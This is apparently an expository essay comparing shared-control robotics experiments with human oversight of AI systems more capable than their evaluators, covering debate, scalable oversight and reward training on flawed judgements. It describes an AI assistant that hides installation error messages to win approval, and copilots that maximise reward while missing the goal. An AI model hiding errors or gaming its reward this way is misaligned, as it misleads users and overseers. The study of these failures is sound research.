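# Why shared-control experiments poorly predict oversight of systems humans cannot evaluate

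## Helping an operator and judging a result

In shared control, a person and a machine jointly steer one system toward the person's goal. For example, the person might drive a wheelchair, guide a surgical robot or fly a drone while the machine adjusts the commands. In oversight of an AI system, a person judges what the system has done or proposes to do, and corrects or stops it based on that judgement. Both leave a human in charge of something automated, so decades of experiments on shared control may help predict how well people will oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. How much they help depends a great deal on what the person can see.

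Reddy (2022), in *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, had volunteers fly a small, real drone using only the picture from its front camera. They had to land it on a pad with the camera facing a red chair. An automated assistant adjusted the pilot's commands. It had the position of the pad, but no data on which object the pilot wanted in the picture. Within half a minute, it was clear whether the drone was on the pad and the chair was in view.

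Suppose an AI system has designed a nuclear reactor, and a government official must approve or reject it. The official knows that the country wants electricity at a tolerable price and without an accident, but has no training in reactor physics. The file contains thousands of pages of drawings and simulation results, and the AI system answers every question fluently. A flaw in the design may take decades to show if the official approves it, and nobody may ever learn whether a rejected design was sound.

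### From remote handling to learned assistants

Shared control grew out of teleoperation, the control of a machine from a distance, usually by joystick and camera. The nuclear industry needed a way to handle radioactive material from behind shielded windows. Reddy's history begins in 1949 with Ray Goertz's remote manipulator, which joined two mechanical arms. The operator made all the decisions and moved one arm, and the other copied the movement on the far side of the window.

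Greater distances caused delays that better mechanics could not fix. In experiments William Ferrell published in 1965, operators working with a delayed signal made a movement, waited for the feedback and then corrected. The time they needed grew in proportion to the delay. Two years later, Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan introduced supervisory control, in which the operator sends a high-level command, often just a goal, and a routine at the remote end works out the movements.

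*Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2025) traces the name "shared control" to the early 1970s, when engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built systems that observed the operator's inputs, inferred the task and took suitable control actions. The name "shared autonomy" followed about twenty years later with ROTEX, a German space robot that handled small sensor-guided jobs, such as turning a shaft, by itself. Many researchers use the two names interchangeably.

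For a long time, engineers wrote the assistant's rules by hand. Potential fields, for instance, nudge a robot away from obstacles, and virtual fixtures confine its motion to a permitted path, much as a ruler guides a pencil. Some assistants now learn their behaviour from data instead, and papers on them borrow terms from aviation. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), for example, calls the human the pilot and the assistant the copilot. Language models are the most recent addition. Hagenow and colleagues surveyed shared-control papers and found no language models in those from 2020 to 2023 and three in those from 2024, mostly used for specifying tasks or inferring what a user meant.

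### A hidden goal

None of these changes gave the machine direct access to what the operator wants. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) formulated this problem in what has become the standard way.

Let $x$ be the state of the world, such as the position of a robot arm and the objects around it. Let $g$ be the user's goal, for example a particular object to grasp. The user knows $g$ and the machine does not. At each step the user gives an input $u$, say a push on a joystick, and the machine then chooses its own action $a$. The model includes a probability $p(u \mid x, g)$ for each input under each goal. Inputs that serve the goal cheaply are likely, and the probability falls off exponentially as the cost rises. Every input is therefore evidence about the goal, and Bayes' rule converts the inputs so far, $u_{1:t}$,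 into a belief:

$$p(g \mid u_{1:t}) = \frac{p(u_{1:t} \mid g)\, p(g)}{\sum_{g'} p(u_{1:t} \mid g')\, p(g')}$$

Suppose a cup and a plate are equally likely targets at the start, and that a push to the left has probability 0.8 if the user wants the cup and 0.2 if the user wants the plate. One push to the left raises the probability of the cup from 0.5 to 0.8. A second raises it to about 0.94.

The machine then picks the action with the lowest expected cost, $\sum_g p(g \mid u_{1:t})\, Q_g(x, u, a)$, where $Q_g$ is the remaining cost if the goal is $g$. (Other researchers use reward, which is cost with the sign flipped.) Whether an action is good depends on $g$. Javdani and colleagues also explicitly assume that the machine is uncertain only about the user's goal, an assumption that matters a good deal for any comparison with oversight.

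Theorists of AI assistants have adopted the same structure from robotics. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human observes. Because they share the reward, the human has an incentive to teach and the robot has an incentive to learn. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends such games from about ten possible parameters to roughly $10^{400}$, which is closer to the range of goals people bring to an assistant. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human still knows the objective and the robot initially does not.

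In this setup, a human who knows $\theta$ and observes the state can work out the reward for whatever the robot has just done. The model therefore assumes that the human can judge results, and work on inferring $\theta$ cannot test that assumption.

Reddy states the premise of this line of research: "Humans generally know what they want, but can have trouble achieving it". Reddy attributes this trouble to systematic biases in perception and planning. A pilot may misjudge how far the drone is tilting, or expect it to respond faster than it does. Reddy adds that machines generally have no information about what their operators want, but can often sense and control complex systems without such biases. It is therefore sensible for the person to supply the goal and the machine to supply the skill.

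### A hidden value

The reactor official has no trouble conveying the goal, which the AI system has in writing, but has no way to tell whether the design meets it.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when necessary to reduce risk. They wrote partly in response to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires natural persons to oversee high-risk systems. In their account, an overseer can catch errors only if the errors are detectable, the overseer is able to identify them, and the intervention works. The official meets the last condition, since a refusal would stop the project.

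Scalable oversight, sometimes called amplified oversight, refers to methods for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, usually with the help of other AI systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the term. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues were concerned with making effective use of limited human oversight during training. By 2022, the problem had become one of supervising systems that, in the words of Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Money can partly solve a shortage of human attention, but a shortage of human ability is harder to fix. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production.

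Let $V(y)$ be the true value of a result $y$, and $J(y)$ the verdict of the evaluator, the person who decides whether the result is accepted or rewarded. Shared control can usually treat the two as equal, because the pilot looks at the picture and sees the chair. In oversight, $J$ is used in place of $V$, and the two can differ.

The difference would matter less if it were random noise. But the usual way of training AI models on human judgement, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people compare outputs and then adjusts the model toward whatever they prefer. It pushes up $J$, and raises $V$ only so far as the two go together. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out the consequences for evaluators who see only part of what a system did. Let $s$ be the full history of events and $o$ the part that the evaluator observes. The evaluator forms a belief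 $B(s' \mid o)$ about which history $s'$ might lie behind the observation, and scores what happened by its expected value under that belief:

$$J(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, V(s')$$

(Their own symbols are $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ for the apparent return and $G$ for the true one.)

Their running example is an AI assistant that installs software. When an installation fails, the assistant can hide the error message by redirecting it to a place where the operating system discards it. Suppose a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and that a user who sees no errors is 80 percent confident that the installation worked. The user then scores a visible failure 0 and a hidden one 0.8, though both are worth 0, so training on these scores teaches the assistant to hide errors.

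Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a system learns to maximise its apparent value to an evaluator who sees only part of what happens, and it ends up worse than the best achievable system, it makes its results look better than they are, gives up real value to look good, or both. The proof assumes that a given history always yields the same observation, and that the evaluator reasons more consistently than people do, which the researchers consider an optimistic simplification. They also show that training can sometimes recover the true value if it accounts for what the evaluator could see, but in other cases no amount of feedback is enough to determine it.

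When the verdict is yes or no, the false acceptance rate, the share of bad results that an evaluator approves, is a natural measure of the danger. Overall accuracy can hide it. If 95 of 100 designs are sound and an evaluator approves all 100, the evaluator is right 95 percent of the time but has a false acceptance rate of 100 percent. Over-reliance, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, leads to this combination of high accuracy and frequent false acceptance.

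Mistakes are also easier to correct in shared control than in judging a result. If the robot arm drifts toward the plate when the user wants the cup, the user pushes the other way, and the push is new evidence about $g$. When the official approves a flawed reactor, there is no such signal, and if the approval feeds into training, the next design will have whatever features made the flawed one convincing.

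### Five conditions

The drone landing meets five conditions that make it easy to study and learn from. These conditions do not always occur together, so any experiment offered as evidence about oversight is worth checking for each one separately.

1. Known goal. The person knows what they want before the machine acts. The drone pilots received a target object at the start of each flight.
2. Visible outcome. Once the machine has finished, the person can see whether they got what they wanted.
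3. Information only the human has. The person holds something that the result depends on and the machine lacks, in this case the identity of the target.
4. Independent scoring. Someone or something other than the evaluator under test establishes the ground truth, meaning the correct verdict on the result. Motion tracking registered whether the drone was on the pad, and the experimenter judged where the camera pointed.
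5. Cheap repeated trials. An attempt is short and a failure does little harm, so the experimenter can run many.

The reactor meets the known-goal condition only roughly, since "without an accident" leaves open how small a risk is small enough and who should bear it. The official can help there, with a sense of what risks the public will accept, but can add nothing to the AI system's information about whether the cooling system will work. The outcome won't be visible for decades, and the trial can't be repeated. Independent scoring would take a better judge than the official, perhaps a panel of reactor engineers, and if the design is beyond them too, nobody can score it.

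A visible outcome and independent scoring are easy to confuse because a drone on a landing pad provides both. But a researcher can know the answer when the participant does not, and experiments with known answers rely on this. Anthropic proposes tasks that human specialists can do but unaided participants cannot. The specialists' answers supply $V$ and the participants supply $J$, so researchers can measure the difference between them. This works only as far as the specialists' knowledge extends, and systems that outperform everyone are beyond that point.

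The condition about private information is suspect for another reason. Researchers often hope for complementarity, where a human and an AI together do better than either alone. The drone task nearly guarantees this because the experimenter tells only the pilot which object is the target, so a copilot flying alone can face the right one only by luck. The improvement from adding a person therefore reflects the task as much as it reflects people, and it gives little reason to expect an improvement where the AI system already has the instructions and all the relevant knowledge.

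### Missing information and missing competence

Evaluators may be unable to tell whether a result is good for two different reasons. One is an information gap, in which the evaluator would judge correctly if shown everything relevant but is not shown it. The hidden error message is an example. Anyone who can install software can understand "installation failed", so restoring that one line of output would correct the verdict.

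In a competence gap, the evaluator could not judge correctly even if shown everything relevant. With every drawing, the full simulation code and a year to study them, the official still could not tell whether the reactor would survive a loss of coolant. More disclosure may even do harm if it makes the official feel better informed.

The boundary between an information gap and a competence gap is not always clear. Suppose the software assistant hides nothing, but its log runs to thousands of lines and the user misses the one that records the failure. This is best treated as an information gap, since a patient reader would find the line. Competence also varies between evaluators, so a nuclear engineer might not have the official's competence gap.

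Research on debate already contains a version of this distinction. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) separates "information asymmetric" debates, where the debaters can consult a text that the judge cannot, from "capability asymmetric" ones, where the judge is a weaker model. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) expresses capability asymmetry as an inequality. Each participant has a capability $\kappa$, accuracy rises with $\kappa$, and the judge's $\kappa_J$ is lower than that of at least one of the systems giving advice. A single number is convenient for proofs, but it cannot show whether a judge only needs a document or would not understand it.

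*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models as stand-ins for human judges. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate led to better answers than leaving the judge to answer alone. Results were mixed on tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the debaters had no such advantage, so a method that gives judges missing information may not make up for a lack of skill.

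A later study of debate with human judges was more encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological claims outside their expertise, and gave the debaters no privileged text. Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3 percent correct to 57.6 percent. Judges who heard from a single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not improve (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after). Still, more than two in five verdicts after a debate were wrong, on questions with only two options. It is also unclear how much of the gap between debaters and judges was one of competence. A layperson with an encyclopedia could settle one of the topics, whether supersonic airliners ever existed, but nobody could settle the safety of a reactor that way.

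### What shared-control studies measure

Hagenow and colleagues provide the best available evidence on how researchers test shared control. They searched two large robotics outlets and the journal *Science Robotics* for the years 2020 to 2024, found 405 candidate papers, and kept the 195 that implemented a shared-control method. Of these, 41 had fewer than two participants, which typically meant they had no user evaluation or only an informal one, such as a demonstration by the researchers. Studies with more than two participants had a median of 10. Small studies often relied on experts such as surgeons. Most experiments lasted less than an hour.

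The most common measure was the NASA task load index, a questionnaire in which people rate how demanding they found a task. The next most common were tracking error, effort, success rate and completion time. These measures match the purposes of the methods. In 111 of the papers, the main benefit to the human was better-quality input, and in another 74 it was that the human had to provide less input or spend less time.

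All of these measures assume that somebody can see the outcome. Tracking error is the distance between the path a robot took and the path it should have taken, so someone must know the correct path. A success rate needs a test for success. Completion time needs a moment at which the task is complete. For the reactor official that moment is the signature, which comes just as quickly on a bad design as on a good one. People can report their workload and effort without knowing how well they did, but an official who signed without reading the file would report the lowest workload of all. A lower workload is therefore a benefit only if the work still gets done properly.

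Ten people are often enough in a shared-control experiment to show that an assistant halves the time it takes to pick up a cup, because every attempt yields a measurement and the effect is large. Estimating a false acceptance rate, or how often evaluators accept bad results, requires more data. If one result in a hundred is bad, ten evaluators who review thirty results each will see about three bad ones in total, which is far too few for an estimate. The experimenter can plant more bad results, but only by already knowing which results are bad.

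## A robot arm that infers which object its user wants

Picking up a cup with a joystick-controlled robot arm meets all five conditions. The user knows which cup they want, can see whether the gripper has closed on it, and can try again within a minute. The robot doesn't know which cup the user wants, but the experimenter does, usually from having chosen it. Users welcome help because a joystick moves in only two or three directions, while an arm may have seven joints.

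### From steering to a belief

The robot starts with a fixed list of candidate objects and a prior probability for each. To update these probabilities with Bayes' rule, it needs a measure of how poor the user's path would be as a route to each object.

Losey (2024), in *Shared Autonomy*, a lecture at Virginia Tech, illustrates this with two objects on a grid. The gripper started at (0, 5) and has reached (5, 3). Object A is at (5, 2), one unit away, and object B is at (8, 3), three units away. A rule that looks only at the remaining distance gives A a probability of 0.75. But someone who wanted A would have taken a strange route. The trip to A through the gripper's current position is 6.39 units long, against 5.83 in a straight line, a detour of 0.55. For B the detour is only 0.14. If $d_g$ is the detour for goal $g$, then

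$$P(g \mid \text{path}) \propto P(g)\, e^{-\beta d_g}$$

where $\beta$ sets how heavily the model penalises detours. With equal priors, B comes out ahead, with a probability of 0.60 if $\beta$ is 1 and 0.89 if $\beta$ is 5. The robot repeats the calculation as the user steers.

### Mixing two commands

The robot then has to act on this belief. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, showed that many existing forms of assistance fit one formula:

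$$\text{robot action} = (1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha P$$

Here $U$ is the user's command, $P$ is the robot's best command for the most likely goal, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (direct teleoperation) to 1 (full autonomy). They argued that $\alpha$ should depend on how confident the robot is in its prediction.

An earlier experiment shows why confidence matters. In Dragan and Srinivasa's *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), eight students moved their own arms to steer a robot toward the farther of two objects. In a "timid" mode the robot never took full control, and in an "aggressive" mode it took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. The average task took about 28 seconds, and tasks where the robot predicted the wrong object took 30.1 seconds longer than those where it was right. On hard tasks with a correct prediction, the aggressive mode was faster for every user. Dragan and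 Srinivasa estimated that the aggressive mode would save time overall only if the robot was wrong in fewer than 16 percent of cases.

When the robot predicted the wrong object and the arm headed for it, users quickly moved against it, the robot's confidence fell, and the arm followed them again. Dragan and Srinivasa also proved that a user can always steer out of a stuck position unless the robot is set up to cancel or ignore every input, a guarantee that helps a user who knows which way to steer.

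Even in this easy setting, where people could see which object the arm ended up holding, they sometimes misjudged what the robot was doing. Some followed its motion in the aggressive mode without realising that they were no longer in control. Others, according to Dragan and Srinivasa in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, stopped trusting that mode after seeing it go wrong, and could not tell from the arm's motion whether it was right.

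### Two cups

Blending works poorly when the robot is unsure which object the user wants. Suppose two cups stand 30 centimetres ahead of the gripper, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 centimetres to the right. The robot assigns a probability of 0.55 to the left cup and 0.45 to the right. If $\alpha$, the robot's share of the motion, rises linearly from 0 when the cups are tied to 1 when the robot is certain, it is 0.1 here. The user's joystick still supplies nine tenths of the motion, and the remaining tenth pulls toward the left cup, which the user may not want.

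Hindsight optimisation, the method of Javdani and colleagues, minimises expected cost over all possible goals instead of picking the most likely one. If cost is the distance left to travel, three 10-centimetre moves compare as follows.

| Move | Left to travel if the user wants the left cup | Left to travel if the user wants the right cup | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the left cup | 21.6 cm | 24.4 cm | 22.9 cm |
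| Straight ahead | 22.4 cm | 22.4 cm | 22.4 cm |
| Toward the right cup | 24.4 cm | 21.6 cm | 23.1 cm |

Moving straight ahead is the best of the three options, although it is not the most direct route to either cup. The robot can fully help with the forward part of the journey while it is still very uncertain which cup the user wants. This advantage lasts only while the same movement helps to reach both cups. Once the gripper is level with the cups and directly between them, moving a centimetre toward the left cup reduces the expected distance by only a tenth of a centimetre, so the robot needs more information about the user's goal.

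An exact solution would have to plan for every belief the robot might later hold, which takes far too much computation. Javdani and colleagues instead use an approximation that scores each action as if the robot will learn the true goal right afterwards. A robot that plans this way never moves just to find out what the user wants, and it relies on the user to keep steering.

### Faster, but not always preferred

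In user studies by Javdani and colleagues, people reached their goals faster and with less input when they used hindsight optimisation than when they used methods that assist only after predicting a goal. In one task, the predictor was not confident for 69 percent of the execution time, and a method that waited for confidence would have left users to steer unaided during that time. When a person and a robot shared a workspace and each did part of the job, hindsight optimisation also reduced the person's idle time and collisions with the robot.

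Direct teleoperation did worse than full autonomy on every objective measure, yet people tended to prefer it. One user missed the marshmallow they wanted. A robot can deliver the wrong marshmallow quickly and with no effort from the user, so time and effort are poor measures of what that person lost.

Other studies also find that people will give up some performance for control. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive arm for three weeks. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but those who steered manually were more satisfied at the end. In their own experiment, Collier and colleagues had 24 people grasp objects at five levels of assistance, without telling them the level. As the robot's share of the command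 rose, people felt less in control. Those who felt more in control tended to take longer, less efficient paths (a correlation of 0.52).

How much control people want is less clear. When Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial to set the robot's share of control, the average setting was at or near one half in 53.6 percent of trials, around full assistance in about 20 percent, and at zero in under 5 percent. The settings near one half may not show a preference for compromise, because the dial started there and participants didn't touch it in two thirds of the trials. Participants had also been told that speed did not matter, so they had less reason to give up control.

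The kind of control also matters. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), people rated household robots at four levels of autonomy. A robot programmed by the user largely preserved the user's sense of agency, even though it acted autonomously. For high-risk tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, participants had a significantly stronger preference for robots that prioritised their control.

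The wish to choose is a fact about people, so it may well carry over to oversight. If it grows with the stakes, the public may insist that a human official approve a reactor even if human approval makes the decisions worse. But a parent who wants control over the snack knows about the allergy and can read the label, whereas the official could want control without any comparable knowledge.

Feeling in control is not good evidence of effective oversight either. According to one leading theory, which Collier and colleagues use, the feeling comes from comparing an action's expected result with its actual one. When the official refuses a design, they expect the project to stop, and it does. That match could give them a strong sense of control even if they refuse the sound designs and approve the dangerous ones.

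### When the goal is not on the list

Everything so far assumes that the user's goal is among the robot's candidates. Suppose the user is reaching for a bowl the robot has not listed. Their path might have a probability of 0.001 if they wanted the left cup and 0.00001 if they wanted the right one. Neither cup explains the path well, but Bayes' rule compares them only with each other and gives the left cup a probability of 0.99.

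In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) tested a simulated arm whose operator steered toward a goal that was not on the robot's list. The robot's belief in a wrong goal quickly went to 1, and a rule that set $\alpha$ by that belief would have taken all control from the operator. Their method estimates $\beta$ separately for each goal instead of fixing it in advance. A low estimate means the user's path is too inefficient for that goal to explain it. If the estimates are low for every goal, the robot hands control back, and the user can demonstrate the new task for the robot to add to its list.

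Eleven people tested this by controlling the simulated arm with a keyboard. On tasks missing from the list, they made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with ordinary blending, and did about as well as with no assistance. One measure was misleading in a pouring task, where users failed to pour the cup with ordinary blending but the motion looked efficient. The blending had forced them toward the wrong place and smoothed out their attempts to resist. Zurek and colleagues noticed the problem because they knew what the users were trying to do.

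A language model can now write the list of possible goals. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model proposes goals that make sense in the scene and updates them as the scene changes. For example, it might suggest putting food in an oven after the oven is opened. The robot helps only when its belief in one goal exceeds 0.8, and then it supplies only a tenth of the motion command. If the user's steering fits none of the proposed goals, the user gets full control.

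Twelve people tried the system. They succeeded about as often and as quickly as with direct teleoperation but spent less time steering. Eleven of them preferred it to the alternatives, so people do not always prefer to do everything themselves. They complained about systems that resisted their commands or kept interrupting with wrong guesses. Fu and colleagues also found that users still had to correct fine-grained mistakes in the skills the language model wrote, which they could do because they could see what the arm was getting wrong.

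### When the user cannot recognise the goal

A better list of candidates does not help a user who can state an aim but cannot tell which candidate meets it. Suppose both cups hold water and look identical, but one is contaminated. The user knows they want the clean one, and both cups are already on the list.

The user guesses left and pushes the joystick that way. With the probabilities from the earlier cup-and-plate example, two pushes raise the probability the robot assigns to the user heading for the left cup from 0.5 to about 0.94. This prediction is sensible, but the chance that the left cup is clean is still one half. The robot helps the user reach the cup quickly, and an experimenter who counts successful grasps records a success every time, even though half of the users drink contaminated water.

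None of the remedies above detects the problem. The user steers efficiently toward a listed object, so the method of Zurek and colleagues finds nothing unusual. If it handed back control, the user would have no better idea where to go. Hindsight optimisation can hedge between the two cups while the user hesitates, but it too learns the goal from the user's steering. A designer could add a separate belief about which cup is clean, but the user's joystick pushes would provide no information for updating it.

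If the robot had a sensor that detects the contaminant, and the left cup were contaminated, the robot should go right, against the user's push. To the user this would look just like a wrong prediction, so they would steer against the arm, as the students did. The robot's confidence would fall, and it would take them to the contaminated cup. Yielding to the user corrects mistakes when the user has better information than the robot, but here it would cause one. Ignoring the joystick would solve this only if the sensor works, and the user can't check that by looking at the cups.

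A reliable label on each cup would give the user the missing information. The reactor official lacks the competence to evaluate the designs. An AI system could propose ten designs, keep the list up to date and carry out whichever one the official picked, but the official would still be unable to judge between them.

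## A copilot for a landing game and a drone

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) built a copilot that learns by trial and error from a reward. A robot arm that infers its user's goal needs a list of candidate objects and a model of how people steer toward each one. The copilot doesn't need either of these, or equations for how the vehicle moves. The researchers tested it in a video game and then on the camera drone that had to land facing a red chair.

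The game is Lunar Lander, a common test problem for learning programs. The player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, whose position changes each flight. A flight lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds. At each step the player can steer left, right or not at all, with the main engine on or off, which makes six possible actions. Only the player is shown where the flags are. The copilot receives eight numbers that describe the craft, such as its position, speed and tilt, and can learn from them to keep the craft upright.

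### Learning from key presses

Reddy and colleagues feed the player's key press to the copilot together with the eight numbers, as if it were one more sensor reading. Let $s$ be the state of the craft and $u$ the player's input. The copilot learns a function $Q(s, u, a)$, the total future reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts well afterwards. The method, Q-learning, moves each estimate toward

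$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', u', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ and $u'$ are the next state and input, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards.

This formula does not include the flags. But a player who wants to land on the left presses left more often, and the flight is more likely to end in a successful landing when the copilot follows those presses. Over hundreds of flights, the values come to reflect the link between the player's presses and the landing site. The copilot never forms an explicit belief about the goal. In simulations where it had a good model of the pilot and a list of possible goals, explicit inference worked better.

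The reward has two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{feedback}}$$

The designers write $R_{\text{general}}$ in advance to cover whatever is useful for any goal. In the game, it penalises speed and tilt. $R_{\text{feedback}}$ depends on what the user wants. At the end of the flight, it gives a large bonus if the craft has landed at the intended site and a large penalty if it has crashed or flown off the screen. The copilot receives this value without having a formula for it. Because the general part needs no user, the copilot can learn to fly steadily in simulation before it trains with a person, who would tire of hundreds of early crashes.

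### Choosing the action

A copilot that always took the action with the highest value would often ignore the player. People steer by watching what their commands do, so if the commands have no effect, their input soon becomes less informative. Reddy and colleagues therefore use a compromise. They subtract the lowest value from all the others, which gives the worst action a score $Q'$ of zero. The copilot then considers only the actions for which

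$$Q'(a) \ge (1-\alpha)\, Q'(a^*)$$

where $a^*$ is the best action, and it executes whichever of them is closest to the player's command. Closeness is the number of settings, steering and engine, on which two actions agree.

Here $\alpha$ is the copilot's tolerance for poor commands. At 0 the copilot always takes the best action, and at 1 it allows every action, so the player has full control. A higher $\alpha$ therefore gives the human more control, whereas in the blending formula for robot arms it gives the human less.

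Suppose the craft is falling fast and is too far to the right. Suppose also that four of the six actions have $Q'$ values of 10, 7, 3 and 0, and that $\alpha$ is 0.6. The threshold is then 0.4 × 10 = 4.

| Player's command | $Q'$ | Allowed? | Action executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine on, steer left | 10 | Yes | Engine on, steer left |
| Engine on, no steering | 7 | Yes | Engine on, no steering |
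| Engine off, steer left | 3 | No | Engine on, steer left |
| Engine off, no steering | 0 | No | Engine on, no steering |

If the player steers left but forgets the engine, the copilot steers left and turns on the engine. If the player chooses to coast, the copilot turns on the engine but doesn't steer, although steering left as well would have scored higher. It corrects only the dangerous part of the command. If $\alpha$ were 0.2, the threshold would be 8, and the copilot would take the first action for every command in the table. If $\alpha$ were 0.8, the threshold would be 2, and the player could steer left with the engine off.

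(The table holds the values fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. In the real system they change with the player's input, because the input is evidence about the landing site.)

### Simulated pilots, players and a drone

Reddy and colleagues began with simulated pilots, each with a different weakness. A slow pilot had an 85 percent chance of repeating its previous action at each step. An error-prone pilot took wrong actions, and a third steered toward the flags but never used the main engine.

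| Pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
| Error-prone | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Steering only | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |
| No pilot | – | 3% | – | 16% |

The copilot crashed in 16 percent of flights without a pilot, slightly less often than with the slow pilot, but it rarely landed at the right site. Counting only crashes would make the slow pilot seem to hurt performance.

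Some of the help had little to do with understanding the pilot, because flying steadily is useful to almost anyone. A copilot trained without any pilot brought the slow pilot's success rate to 29 percent, compared with 31 percent for one trained with the slow pilot.

Twelve people then played 30 episodes in each condition, with $\alpha$ at 0.6. The standard game was too hard for them, so Reddy and colleagues made the craft's legs more resistant to impact. They also set $\alpha$ to 0 whenever the player pressed no key, and added a key for deliberately doing nothing. Every participant succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot than without it. Compared with the copilot alone, the teams again succeeded more often and crashed more often. Players said the copilot was particularly helpful in avoiding crashes, but they found it somewhat inconsistent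 and thought it stabilised the craft too much, which slowed the descent.

Four people flew the real drone, 20 times in each condition. Whenever the pilot pressed a key, $\alpha$ was 1 and the pilot had full control. Otherwise $\alpha$ was 0 and the copilot flew. Pilots usually turned the camera toward the object first and then let the copilot fly to the pad, which they rarely reached by themselves. Reddy and colleagues describe this evidence as mainly anecdotal. It matters chiefly because it shows that the method can work on a physical machine.

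### A reward that is correct by construction

In the general description of the method, $R_{\text{feedback}}$ comes from the user, who might press a button once per flight to say whether it went well. The experiments used more dependable sources. In the landing game, the signal came from the simulator, which has the exact position of the flags. For the drone, it came from motion tracking and from the experimenter, who knew the target object and pressed a button to record a judgment of where the camera pointed.

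The algorithm gets its ground truth from a terminal reward that is correct by construction. The copilot can earn this reward only by achieving what the pilot was trying to do, so training it to maximize the reward is safe.

The same algorithm would still learn to succeed if the signal were sometimes wrong at random. Suppose the bonus is 100, the penalty is −100, and the experimenter presses the wrong button at random in one flight out of five. A real success then receives 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 on average, and a real failure receives −60. The errors mostly cancel out, and success still receives the higher reward, but the copilot needs more flights to learn, and the general part of the reward carries relatively more weight.

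Errors that follow a pattern don't cancel out. Suppose the red chair and a grey chair look the same on the experimenter's poor video feed, so the experimenter approves both. The pilot wants the red chair, which requires a longer turn. A copilot that helps the pilot face the red chair finishes in time on 60 percent of flights, while one that turns to the grey chair finishes in time on 90 percent. Training on these approvals favours the grey chair. The recorded success rate rises from 60 to 90 percent, while the true rate falls from 60 percent to zero.

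The rule for choosing actions gives the pilot only limited protection. Turning toward the red chair now has a lower value than turning toward the grey one, and if that value falls below the threshold, the copilot overrides a pilot who is steering correctly. A pilot who sees the wrong chair in the picture will object. If the pilot can't tell the chairs apart either, the training looks successful to everyone involved. An evaluator with this kind of consistent blind spot rewarded the software assistant that learned to hide its error messages.

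One later experiment comes close to testing a faulty signal. Backman, Kulić and Chung (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, trained a copilot on a five-term reward, then removed some of the terms one at a time. One term penalised distance from the platform the pilot wanted, and another rewarded a safe landing on any platform. Without the distance term, the copilot landed simulated novices' drones on the wrong platform. Removing it made no difference for more skilled simulated pilots, because their steering already took the drone close to the right platform.

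Backman and colleagues trained each version only once, and their altered reward was incomplete rather than mistaken. Still, the result suggests that a flaw in the reward most harms people whose own input is least accurate. The reactor official would be worse off than any of these novices, who at least had a roughly correct idea of where to go.

### Later copilots

Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, dropped the feedback term. Their copilot adds a correction to the pilot's command, and it learns to make the corrections as small as possible while keeping the general reward above a set level, which in practice mostly means not crashing. With its help, sixteen people succeeded in about 90 percent of their Lunar Lander flights, compared with 30 to 80 percent for participants in the 2018 study, although the two studies used different versions of the game.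 The copilot also helped them fly to a floating target, a task it had not trained for.

Some of Schaff and Walter's simulations show how a copilot can do well on its reward and badly at the task. One slow simulated pilot reached its target in 68 percent of drone flights when flying alone, but in only 6 percent with a copilot trained on slow pilots. Yet the crash rate fell from 23 percent to under 1 percent, and the average reward rose from −24 to −0.3. The copilot held the drone so steady that it seldom reached the target. Schaff and Walter could see the problem because they recorded whether the drone reached its target as well as its reward.

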